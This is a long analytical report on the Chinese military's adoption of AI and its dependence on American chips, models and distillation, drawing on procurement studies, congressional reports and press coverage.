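# China's military use of AI and its dependence on US frontier models

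## What the question is and what "dependence" means

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, is building artificial intelligence (AI) into its command posts, intelligence work, weapons and supply system. The United States is doing the same with its own forces, and American companies make the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best Chinese models are some months behind. Many of their developers trained them on American-designed chips, and some also trained them on text from American models. The question is whether China would follow a US lead in military AI by its own efforts or by drawing on American models.

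Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On this view, faster American progress helps China advance too, and slower American progress leaves it with less to copy. The opposing view is that China advances independently, so any American pause helps it compete. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, took this second view when he put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that urges people to work on AI risk, quotes him in order to disagree. The two sides often argue about different things, because "dependence" can mean several things.

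### The PLA and intelligentization

The PLA calls this effort intelligentization, which means building AI into command, intelligence, weapons and logistics. Official Chinese accounts place it after two earlier stages, mechanization and informatization. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the first as the adoption of modern machinery and the second as the adoption of networks, information systems and data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2025), informatization has guided PLA modernization since the mid-2000s, and the call for intelligentization is more recent. The stages overlap, as the PLA is still working on its networks while it adds AI to them. The AI depends on those networks, for example to deliver radar data to a model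 that sorts radar tracks.

PLA planners hope AI will bring faster decisions and more precise operations. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also has a motive particular to it, which is to use AI decision aids to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. Much of this is still aspiration. According to the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the PLA was still developing the theory and doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare and experimented with different AI tools throughout 2024. The department has an incentive to stress Chinese progress, which makes its caution here somewhat more credible. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Military Times that Chinese scholars acknowledge in their academic literature that the country cannot currently close the overall gap in military AI.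 She also sees a conflict between the PLA's habit of centralized command and the decentralized decisions that AI-enabled operations require.

The PLA does not build most of this technology itself. Probasco and colleagues write that China's defence conglomerates have struggled with it, so the PLA turns to commercial firms through military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian technology into defence. Xi Jinping made the policy a national strategy in 2015 and put himself in charge of the commission that carries it out in 2017. According to the Department of War, the policy works in AI through conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks.

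McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the Chinese government develop China's most capable models, and that the PLA seeks those models for military tasks. If a start-up such as DeepSeek relies on an American input, the PLA therefore relies on it indirectly.

Only part of military AI comes by this route. The software that flies a drone swarm or covers a blind spot in a frigate's air defence can be a small, specialised program developed without a large general-purpose model. Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan told Military Times that the PLA has already overtaken the US military in drone swarms. If this one academic's judgment is right, losing American frontier models might make little difference to a field in which China is strong.

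### How developers make a model, and how people use it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is usually built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model's weights, a very long list of numbers, encode what it has learned. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional commission that monitors economic and security relations with China.

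In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights after each error to improve later predictions. This takes thousands of chips working in parallel for long periods. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions or solve hard problems.

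Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they set a task such as a maths problem, let the model try many times, and adjust its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Post-training now uses much of the compute, the processing power that AI chips supply. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers. Post-training's share of their combined compute was about 5% in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. This shift matters for dependence because a model's answers reveal much of what it learned in post-training. A rival can collect those answers and train on them, a practice called distillation, and skip part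 of the expensive trial and error.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The weights stay fixed while chips calculate an answer from the user's text. Serving millions of people takes a great deal of compute, but a single answer takes very little compared with training. A headquarters with one good server can therefore run a medium-sized model that it could never have trained.

### Open weights, closed weights and networks without the internet

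Leading American companies mostly keep their weights closed. Customers reach a closed model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers. The requests pass through the developer's system, so the developer can refuse them or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and adapt them on their own machines. The developer can't recall the weights once many people have copies.

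Luong attributes the American preference for keeping weights private to trade secrecy, since weights embody expensive know-how about data and training, and a company that publishes them gives some of it away. Meta was the notable exception, with its Llama models. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, with state support, and gain users who build on the models and improve them. Luong leaves open whether they do so as a real strategic preference or out of necessity, given the limits on China's supply of advanced chips.

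An army has good reasons to prefer a model file it can run itself to a connection to a provider's servers. It cannot send secret material over the internet to a company, least of all a foreign one. Connections also fail in war. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think-tank, cites researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology who want models to run close to where the data arise, so that a drone or a forward fire-control post keeps working under jamming. A provider can also cut off access to its service. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed PLA procurement notices for computing and found that most of the buyers wanted chips for their own premises. These notices are published requests for bids, so they show what the PLA wants, not what it uses.

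Chinese military writers know that running models locally has drawbacks. Cheung and Lau found that some fear openly published models make manipulation and data leaks more likely. Others judged the full version of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, too large for small autonomous platforms.

### Four claims that go by the name of dependence

Someone who says that Chinese military AI depends on America could mean any of the following:

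- *Use*: an American input went into the Chinese system.
- *Help*: the system is better, cheaper or earlier because of that input.
- *Need*: Chinese progress would slow without the input, even after Chinese developers turned to the best substitute.
- *Control*: the US government or a US company could in fact withhold the input.

Use is the easiest of these to establish. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Reuters found researchers using American models to write answers and code for training Chinese ones. The findings also support a claim of help, since distillation can preserve selected skills in small systems that cost less to run. But according to the article, distillation cannot reproduce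 a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. And a company that saved money by using American outputs might have achieved the same result without them at a higher price.

Need is harder to establish, because nobody can observe how the same laboratories would have done over the same years without the input. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* expresses the problem as a time lag. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and without American advances to follow they would trail by seven months plus X. Analysts disagree about the size of X. The Hindustan Times reports an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that the gap could almost double without distillation. 80,000 Hours holds that China could not keep up at all without American help.

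There is also evidence on the other side. Chinese laboratories have made real inventions of their own, especially in efficiency, and at least one company has rejected distillation, one of the inputs in dispute. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other firms' models. One Chinese outlet reported that he believed copying can help a company catch up with the leader but is unlikely to take it further; another account says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. If ByteDance keeps to the ban and still keeps pace with Chinese rivals that distil, then X, or at least the part of it that comes from distillation, is smaller than Khan supposes.

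"Dependence" should mean need, or how much Chinese progress would slow if the United States withdrew an input, allowing for substitutes. This sense matters most for policy.

Control over an input depends on its form. A company can close an account. A government can restrict the sale of chips, or their rental through data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on rental in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. But no government can take back a downloaded file or a published method. So China's need for an input and Washington's control over it do not always go together. Washington might gain nothing by cutting off an input that China can easily replace, and it might be unable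 to withhold one that China badly needs.

### A model that the United States cannot take back

By March 2025 the PLA had reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models for non-combat work, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), which cites the South China Morning Post. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, cites Chinese media reports that the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command installed R1-70B, a model that recommends treatments while patient records stay on local servers.

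DeepSeek's R1 family drew on both American chips and an American model. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's chips. According to Luong, DeepSeek also transferred R1's reasoning to smaller models, with up to 70 billion weights, built on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. There is no serious doubt that DeepSeek used these American inputs, and they very likely helped.

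If Washington stopped every chip export to China overnight and every American AI company closed all its Chinese accounts, the hospital's model would give the same answers the next morning. Its weights are stored on the hospital's own server, and inference requires nothing further from DeepSeek, Nvidia or Meta. Any Nvidia chips in that server would keep working until they wore out, and weaker Chinese chips could then replace them. Cheung and Lau describe one PLA supplier, Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computing equipment runs mainly on Huawei processors, and Reuters, in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, found both demand for Huawei chips and use of them among PLA affiliates. The claim of control is therefore false for this model, even though the claim of use is true.

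A US cut-off might affect later generations of models, but it would not affect those already in service. Training a better model takes chips that somebody has to buy, rent or smuggle, and perhaps new output from American models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that limits on compute slow the commercial laboratories and so hamper the PLA as well. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much the laboratories would slow, which procurement notices cannot show.

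### Two senses of the cost of a lead

The capability gap is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. It is also different from a military lead, which is the time by which one side fields a given AI capability before the other. An army that adopts quickly could put a seven-month-old model into service while its rival was still testing a new one.

"The cost of a US lead" is also ambiguous. It can mean what the United States must spend or give up to gain and keep the lead, including spending on research and data centres and the business that American companies lose when they shut out Chinese users. Anthropic might forgo about 5–7% of its revenue through its measures against distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. The United States might also give up some safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a passage that Qian quotes that democracies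 can slow AI development only by as much as they lead. His company competes with the Chinese laboratories and has an interest in this argument, but if he is right, a government that wants to keep its whole lead must leave some safety work undone. Nobody has settled how large the lead should be, either. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

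The phrase can also mean the dangers that a lead would create even if gaining it required no sacrifices. A government that expects to fall behind may act while it still can, and one that is ahead may trust systems it has not tested enough. Probasco and colleagues raise related worries when they warn that relying on AI to interpret world events could make escalation harder to control, and when they recommend talks with Beijing to reduce the chance of miscalculation. Those worries would remain if the two countries were level, so showing that a lead makes them worse requires a further argument.

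A lead that costs the United States little money could still alarm Beijing. If Chinese progress depends heavily on inputs that Washington can withhold, the United States can keep its lead cheaply by refusing access instead of outspending China. Beijing might find a gap that opened abruptly because of an American decision more alarming than one that grew slowly out of better research.

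## What the PLA is buying, and how fast

The PLA buys some of its AI through public requests for proposals, which describe what a system must do and often how soon the supplier must finish it. Companies and institutes bid, and the PLA unit that made the request later publishes a notice naming the winner. Two committees of the US House of Representatives and researchers at two Washington institutions have studied these documents. Their findings are the most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI, and they give a first indication of how soon after a model's release the PLA asks for it.

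### What PLA units ask for

Probasco and colleagues assembled the largest collection, with more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They searched a larger set of procurement documents for keywords, then used GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to assess whether each document concerned AI and to translate the requests. They also read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals. They count a request as AI-related if it supports the development or use of AI or autonomous machines, so a data-management system or a virtual-reality platform can qualify. They found no requests for major weapons.

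Many of the requests concern the sea. PLA units wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, improve the homing of torpedoes and produce three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. They also wanted forecasts of water temperature and measurements of salinity and background noise, because operators need to know what the sea normally sounds like to recognise an unusual sound. Probasco and colleagues connect this interest with American submarines, which are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones. For space, units asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, detect changes in it and predict what the satellite carries.

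Other requests concern command. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted programs that read news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension abroad. Most targeting requests cover the early steps of finding, identifying and tracking a target, and a few cover assessing damage after a strike.

Many of the 9,000 AI requests that the PLA published in two years are for more ordinary uses than missile guidance, such as weather forecasts and gate cameras. One request for base security included over 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another unit wanted to search phones for signs that their owners had gambled online.

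Budgets were mostly small, and many units wanted the finished product within three to six months of signing the contract. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting by trying many cheap prototypes, expecting little of each and quickly learning which ones work. That is plausible, but a short deadline would also suit a unit that buys a modest product, files a report and does not follow up. Many requests also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies. The PLA may still get the newest models, because an older supplier can build a start-up's open-weight model into its own product.

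The study is large but has two weaknesses. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task or technique, because many documents were too vague or combined several, so we don't know what share of the requests concerns submarines or language models. They also withhold references to individual documents, which are no longer online and which they consider sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check their reading. The study mostly leaves drones and robots for later work. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article in which the same researchers, drawing on three years of requests, add unmanned combat vehicles to the list.

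### Who wins the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) compiled 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract. Spread over two years, that total is less than a thousandth of China's annual military spending, which the study estimates at several hundred billion dollars.

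McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 bidders for these small contracts and 1,560 winners, 25 of which took 23% of the contracts. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, they looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. State-owned firms and research institutes with long-standing defence ties made up eleven of the top fifteen. The most successful state firms were China Electronics Technology Group, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and the arms maker Norinco.

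Yet almost three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were companies that report no state ownership. These small companies, two-thirds of them founded after 2010, together won 764 contracts, more than the state firms or the research institutes. They averaged about three contracts each, and the old defence firms are still the largest individual suppliers. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclose about their owners, and they think many of the nominally private ones have informal or hidden ties to the state.

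The award notices also give a rough measure of growth. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% rise, but their counts give about 20%. The value of the awards rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The researchers could not compare full years because a set of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing. This growth is steady but slower than talk of an AI arms race might suggest.

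Both CSET collections end in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 the following month, and interest in language models spread quickly through Chinese institutions. The best counts of Chinese military AI purchases therefore stop just before the period that matters most for the PLA's dependence on frontier models. For 2025 and 2026, there are only examples and one rough tally.

### Language models in the notices

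Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices on a PLA procurement platform, from roughly the six months before October 2025, that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, though most presumably have nothing to do with software. The CSET award data include about 156 AI-related awards a month in late 2024, so purchases that named DeepSeek were probably a minority even among AI purchases. This comparison is loose because the two sources cover different years and different kinds of document.

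Unlike the awards at the top of the CSET ranking, most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined went to private companies. Cheung and Lau suggest that state firms react more slowly to new technology. Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the biggest winners, has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (millions of dollars), all for AI hardware. DeepSeek's weights are free, so the PLA pays for servers and the work of fitting a model into a military system.

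McFaul and Bresnick give the clearest descriptions of individual requests. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system that would translate, extract information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for a DeepSeek-based command system for a group of unmanned vehicles and a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. McFaul and Bresnick chose these examples for an article in favour of limits on American chip sales, in which they also announced a full study of the PLA's language-model purchases. That study does not appear to have come out by November 2026, so readers cannot yet tell whether the examples are typical or just the most striking.

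A joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee added further cases in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several. In the earliest, from October 2024, three months before R1's release, a PLA buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network where staff could adapt them to local needs. The most telling case is a request for comments, which a buyer uses to consult possible suppliers before asking for bids. The buyer wanted four Chinese model families to write software and power AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on an internal network with no internet connection.

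The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Their foreword says the inquiry was meant to examine why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash adopt these models. Evidence that the PLA uses the same models helps the chairmen's argument, and they had no reason to look for notices in which a unit rejected them. Still, the individual notices are specific, and they fit what McFaul and Bresnick found independently. The table lists the notices with a known month that name a language model.

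| Date of notice | What the buyer wanted | Models named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Assistant for a military office network | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | Cyber range for a unit in Anhui Province | DeepSeek "and other large models" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Research on radar-type and infrared signatures | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
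| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek | IANS |
| May, apparently 2026 | Software and agents on an isolated network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| 2 July, apparently 2026 | Medical records and clinical advice, run locally | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
| 10 July, year unclear | Cyber range | DeepSeek | IANS |

PLA buyers increasingly name several model families. They seem to want equipment that lets them swap models, and the hospital buyer would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen. The failure of any single Chinese laboratory would therefore do the PLA little harm. But buying from four laboratories offers less protection if all four rely on the same American chips or train on the outputs of the same American models.

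The two cyber ranges, closed networks on which personnel practise attack and defence, may be one project. McFaul and Bresnick date the range they describe to March 2025, while IANS dates the one in the House report to 10 July and gives no year. Both accounts quote the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which two unrelated buyers would be unlikely to share. But the dates are months apart, and if the July notice is from 2026, McFaul and Bresnick could not have seen it, because they published their article on 20 April that year.

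A PLA buyer can publish several documents for one purchase, from a statement of intent to an open tender, so the later notice could be a second stage of the Anhui project. It could also come from a second unit that copied the first unit's wording. Neither account gives a project number, and IANS does not name the buyer or the province. Until somebody compares the original notices, it is safer to count one cyber range than two.

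### From a model's release to the first request

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the Anhui unit published its request in March. In about two months, the unit had to hear of the model, think of a use for it, write the specifications and get approval to publish them. In May a PLA research laboratory asked for chips to run DeepSeek-70B, probably the 70-billion-weight version of R1 that DeepSeek had published four months earlier. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) also judged that the PLA "very likely rapidly adopted" DeepSeek's models in early 2025.

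Two months is close to the shortest interval such a process allows, and it is probably not the PLA's usual pace. R1 made headlines around the world, so officers with an interest in computers knew of it within days. The March notice is also the earliest that researchers have dated, out of thousands, and other units surely took longer. IANS does not report which versions of GLM, Kimi and MiniMax the buyers wanted, so no interval can be calculated for those models.

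The PLA's interest in DeepSeek may also predate R1. Probasco and colleagues write that some of the requests they studied were for DeepSeek's models, but they give no dates. If those requests belong to their main collection, which ends in December 2024, at least one unit wanted a DeepSeek model before R1 was released. The PLA was certainly interested in language models before then. Requests from 2023 and 2024 include one for a language model that would search the internet for early signs of an epidemic, and another for one that would collect material for influence operations. According to Recorded Future, a state-owned defence research institute applied in December 2024 to patent a military language model for intelligence work, trained on material from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images.

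If a PLA unit requested a system two months after R1's release and its supplier needed three to six months after signing, the unit would have had a product five to eight months after the release, plus the time for bidding. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so at least a year would pass between a new capability appearing in an American model and a PLA prototype using a Chinese equivalent. This is a best case, since it assumes that the unit noticed the model at once, the bidding went smoothly and the supplier delivered on time.

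### What stays out of the notices

Neither CSET study includes classified documents. The public requests are aimed largely at companies that have not worked for the PLA before, so the studies probably overrepresent cheap, commercial and experimental projects. A secret programme to build a military language model on a large cluster of chips would not appear in these data. The House report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they can publish.

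PLA projects can also disappear from public records because they succeed. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that performs well on a public contract may gain access to further contracts by invitation or without competition, and the PLA does not publish these. The public record can therefore show a single small award whether a project failed or the PLA expanded it in secret, so researchers who see few follow-up notices for a product cannot infer that the PLA gave up on it.

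Procurement notices also don't capture the use of open-weight models, because a unit that already owns a suitable server can download Qwen in an afternoon without buying anything. The notices may also miss contacts between the PLA and the laboratories. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees link the bureau to electronic spying and had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between it and the company. The report contains no account of what the visitors discussed.

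Other features of the evidence exaggerate the PLA's activity. Probasco and colleagues included doubtful cases, such as requests for satellite "algorithms" that may be ordinary orbital mechanics and network-security requests that seldom mention AI. A request for proposals may also attract no acceptable bid, or the resulting contract may produce software that nobody uses. Probasco and colleagues say that measuring adoption is beyond their study, and the House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

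The number of notices is also a poor guide to scale. One notice may cover a single laptop or equipment for a whole theatre command, and over a quarter of the award notices give no value. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* reports that about 500 of 3,800 computing records concerned Nvidia products, but this count has the same problem.

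### Which uses need a large language model

No study sorts the notices by whether they call for a large language model, but each task allows a reasonable judgement. Drafting a plan from foreign reports requires processing language, for example, whereas identifying a submarine from sonar does not.

| Use | What PLA units asked for | What does the main work | Is a large language model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
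| Drone and satellite vision | Finding ships, vehicles and camouflaged people; judging damage | Image-recognition network | No |
| Sonar | Recognising submarines; better torpedo homing | Sound classifier | No |
| Satellite tracking | Working out orbits and noticing changes | Orbital mechanics, anomaly detection | No |
| Drone groups | Controlling many aircraft at once | Control software, reinforcement learning | Not for flight; perhaps for turning orders into tasks |
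| Planning aids | Combining intelligence, predicting events, proposing plans | Data fusion and forecasting, with a language model for text | For reading reports and drafting plans |
| Translation | Ukrainian and English documents, live audio and video | Translation and speech models | No, though one does it well |
| Cyber operations | Detecting intruders; automated attack on a training range | Anomaly detection for defence, language model for attack | For automated attack |
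| Propaganda | Fake video and audio; messages for particular audiences | Image and voice generators, language model for text | For text in large amounts |
| Office, medical and software work | Drafting records, writing code, running agents | Language model | Yes |

Much of what the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024 needs no language model, including the work on submarines and satellites that Probasco and colleagues single out as a threat to American advantages. To build a sonar classifier, engineers typically convert each recording into a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment. They then train a fairly small network on thousands of these pictures, each labeled with the vessel or background noise that made the sound. The hard part is getting recordings of foreign submarines, which no American language model can supply.

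The separation is not complete. The laboratory that wanted DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B in May 2025 was studying how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors, which does not involve language. McFaul and Bresnick do not explain what the models were for, but the laboratory may have wanted them to write simulation code or search technical papers. Language models can speed up engineers' work in every row of the table in this way, though China could still build the classifier more slowly without them.

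For tasks done mainly by a language model, the PLA does not always need a recent one. The hospital that runs R1-70B would lose little if Chinese AI progress slowed, as would an office that translates documents or drafts records. For planning, the need is less clear. According to Cheung and Lau, specialists at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy found that one of DeepSeek's smaller models reasoned less deeply than R1 and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Stronger models might make fewer such errors, but other Chinese evaluations used small samples, so nobody knows how much better a newer model would have to be before a commander could trust it.

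Cyber attack is different because the opponent improves too. Defenders use new models to find and repair weaknesses in their software, so an attacker with last year's model can find only the weaknesses they missed. The foreword to the House report says that in September 2026 an American developer, which it does not name, tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model. The developer found that the model could build complete cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that the foreword describes as too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may well compete with Zhipu, and the chairmen use its finding to argue for restrictions. But if the finding is right, a unit with a cyber range and a connection for "other large models" could replace DeepSeek with a model much better at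 cyber attack as soon as Zhipu published the weights. A slowdown in Chinese frontier models would hurt the PLA more in cyber attack than in any other use that its notices describe.

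## From purchase to use in military units

A PLA unit could receive a DeepSeek-based system eight months after the model's release and never use it. The adoption delay, the time from a model's release to its routine use by military units, also includes the work after delivery. The unit has to supply data, connect the system to its sensors and networks, test it and train people on it. Its commanders then have to be willing to act on the output. Most of what outsiders know about these steps in the PLA comes from Chinese state media, arms makers, or American institutions that study the PLA as an adversary.

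### The work after delivery

A supplier can use photographs from the internet to train a program that finds warships in drone footage, but the PLA needs the program to recognise a particular American destroyer from above, at night and in haze. The Decoder reports that the PLA lacks many of the datasets needed for this, such as classified images of military platforms and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons. SANA, Syria's state news agency, summarises the November 2026 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission found that Chinese researchers also see the shortage of varied real-world data as an obstacle to better perception in unmanned systems. It thinks data from Russian drones in Ukraine could help, though that footage presumably shows far more tanks than American ships.

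The program must also receive the drone's video and pass a ship's position to whoever can fire on it, who may be in another branch of the military. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of PLA readiness from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, predicts that the PLA would struggle with such joint operations in a major war. The PLA has set up standing joint commands but has yet to adapt its command habits to them. The study also predicts serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that were not planned in advance. Foreign observers told the researchers that the Chinese air force hits stationary targets far better than moving ones, according to *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026). This weakness gives the PLA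 a reason to buy target-recognition software, but the software cannot fix the weakness if a target's position reaches the missile battery too late.

Testing depends on honest records. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, fabricated maintenance records and false evaluation reports among the effects of corruption in the PLA. If a unit reports success regardless of the result, developers can't use its reports to find the program's mistakes. False records can also make a model less accurate. For example, a model trained on fabricated maintenance records will predict breakdowns badly. It is unclear how common such falsification is. Jones and colleagues set out to examine the PLA's weaknesses because they think other studies focus too much on its strengths, and they interviewed military operators from countries that may have to fight the PLA.

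The staff then have to learn when the program is wrong. Ma reports that PLA exercises are often scripted or too easy, and Chinese studies dismiss some pilot training as "nanny-style". If the enemy ships always appear where the script puts them, operators will rarely see the program miss one. Officers and soldiers do get some practice with AI, which The Decoder reports they already use to simulate battlefields and model an enemy's behaviour.

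The last step is the commander's decision to rely on the output. Ma describes a risk-averse culture in which one mistake can end a career. An officer might ignore a recommendation that he can't explain, or he might follow it so that he can blame the machine afterwards. No public evidence shows which is more common. PLA units are also led jointly by a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues think this arrangement could slow decisions in combat. An AI aid that cuts the analysis to seconds would save little time if the two leaders then disagreed.

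### What the PLA has shown in use

The best evidence that units use AI comes from exercises. According to SANA's summary, the commission reported that PLA exercises in 2026 included crewed and uncrewed systems working together, decision aids for commanders, and AI for target recognition and fire allocation. Fire allocation means matching weapons to targets, for example deciding which battery should fire at which ship so that two do not waste missiles on the same one. This is an old mathematical problem that can be solved without a language model. The summary does not include how often the programs were right or whether the units kept them after the exercises.

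The commission also describes equipment that China has displayed this year, including the Atlas drone-swarm system and the Jiutian, a large drone that releases smaller ones. These displays prove that prototypes exist, but military units may not have them.

Other examples rest on Chinese state media. In January 2026 an institution under the PLA tested drone swarms, and state television showed one soldier supervising some 200 drones, according to Military Times. Supervising is much easier than steering, since the drones keep their own formation and the soldier steps in only when something goes wrong. Viewers cannot know how many earlier attempts failed or whether anyone jammed the radio links. In March 2026 an official military website, citing a state media report, said the navy was adding an algorithm to cover blind spots in the air defence of the Qinzhou, a guided-missile frigate that joined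 the fleet in 2025. The ship has taken part in a combat drill in the South China Sea, but Military Times does not connect the drill with the algorithm.

Manufacturers' claims are even weaker evidence. The Reuters article carried by NDTV describes the P60, a vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. Norinco presented it as running on DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. DeepSeek's R1 model was then about a month old, so Norinco had probably added it to an existing vehicle, perhaps to interpret orders, and left the driving to other software.

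The same article reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claim their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they say would take human planners 48 hours. Nobody outside the project has verified this, and the figures look odd. At those rates, planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, too little for real planning, and the system would spend about five thousandths of a second, far too little for a large language model to reason through the scenarios one at a time. More likely, the model set up the problem and an ordinary simulation ran the variations. The speed also doesn't show that the plans were good.

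The reported non-combat uses of DeepSeek, such as the hospital's use of R1-70B, therefore remain the clearest cases of the PLA using a large language model in daily work.

### Purges, flattery and the commander's final say

Xi Jinping has removed many of the people who would decide whether to trust these systems. Another CSIS study counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and 65 more officers missing or possibly purged (Lendon and McCarthy, 2026, *Scale of Xi's military purges could hinder China's ability to fight*). The purges have affected 52% of the PLA's 176 top posts, counting posts that lost more than one holder. In January 2026 they reached Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top leaders with substantial operational experience. This left only Xi and a career discipline inspector on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

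The effect of the purges on AI is uncertain. Torode (2026) reports in *Xi’s military purge ‘creating serious gaps in command’* that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London found the purges had also reached weapons procurement, weapons development and defence academia. These offices choose and test new systems, and officials whose predecessors are in prison over contracts have good reason to delay new ones. Yet the institute calls the effects "temporary" and expects modernisation to continue. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the congressional commission likewise found the build-up had stayed steady.

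Slower reactions may be an early sign of damage from the purges. Bonny Lin, one of the CSIS researchers, told CNN that in 2025 the PLA took 19 and 12 days to launch two exercises in response to events in Taiwan, compared with four days for one in 2024. Three exercises are too few to show whether the purges or something else, such as diplomacy or the weather, caused the delays.

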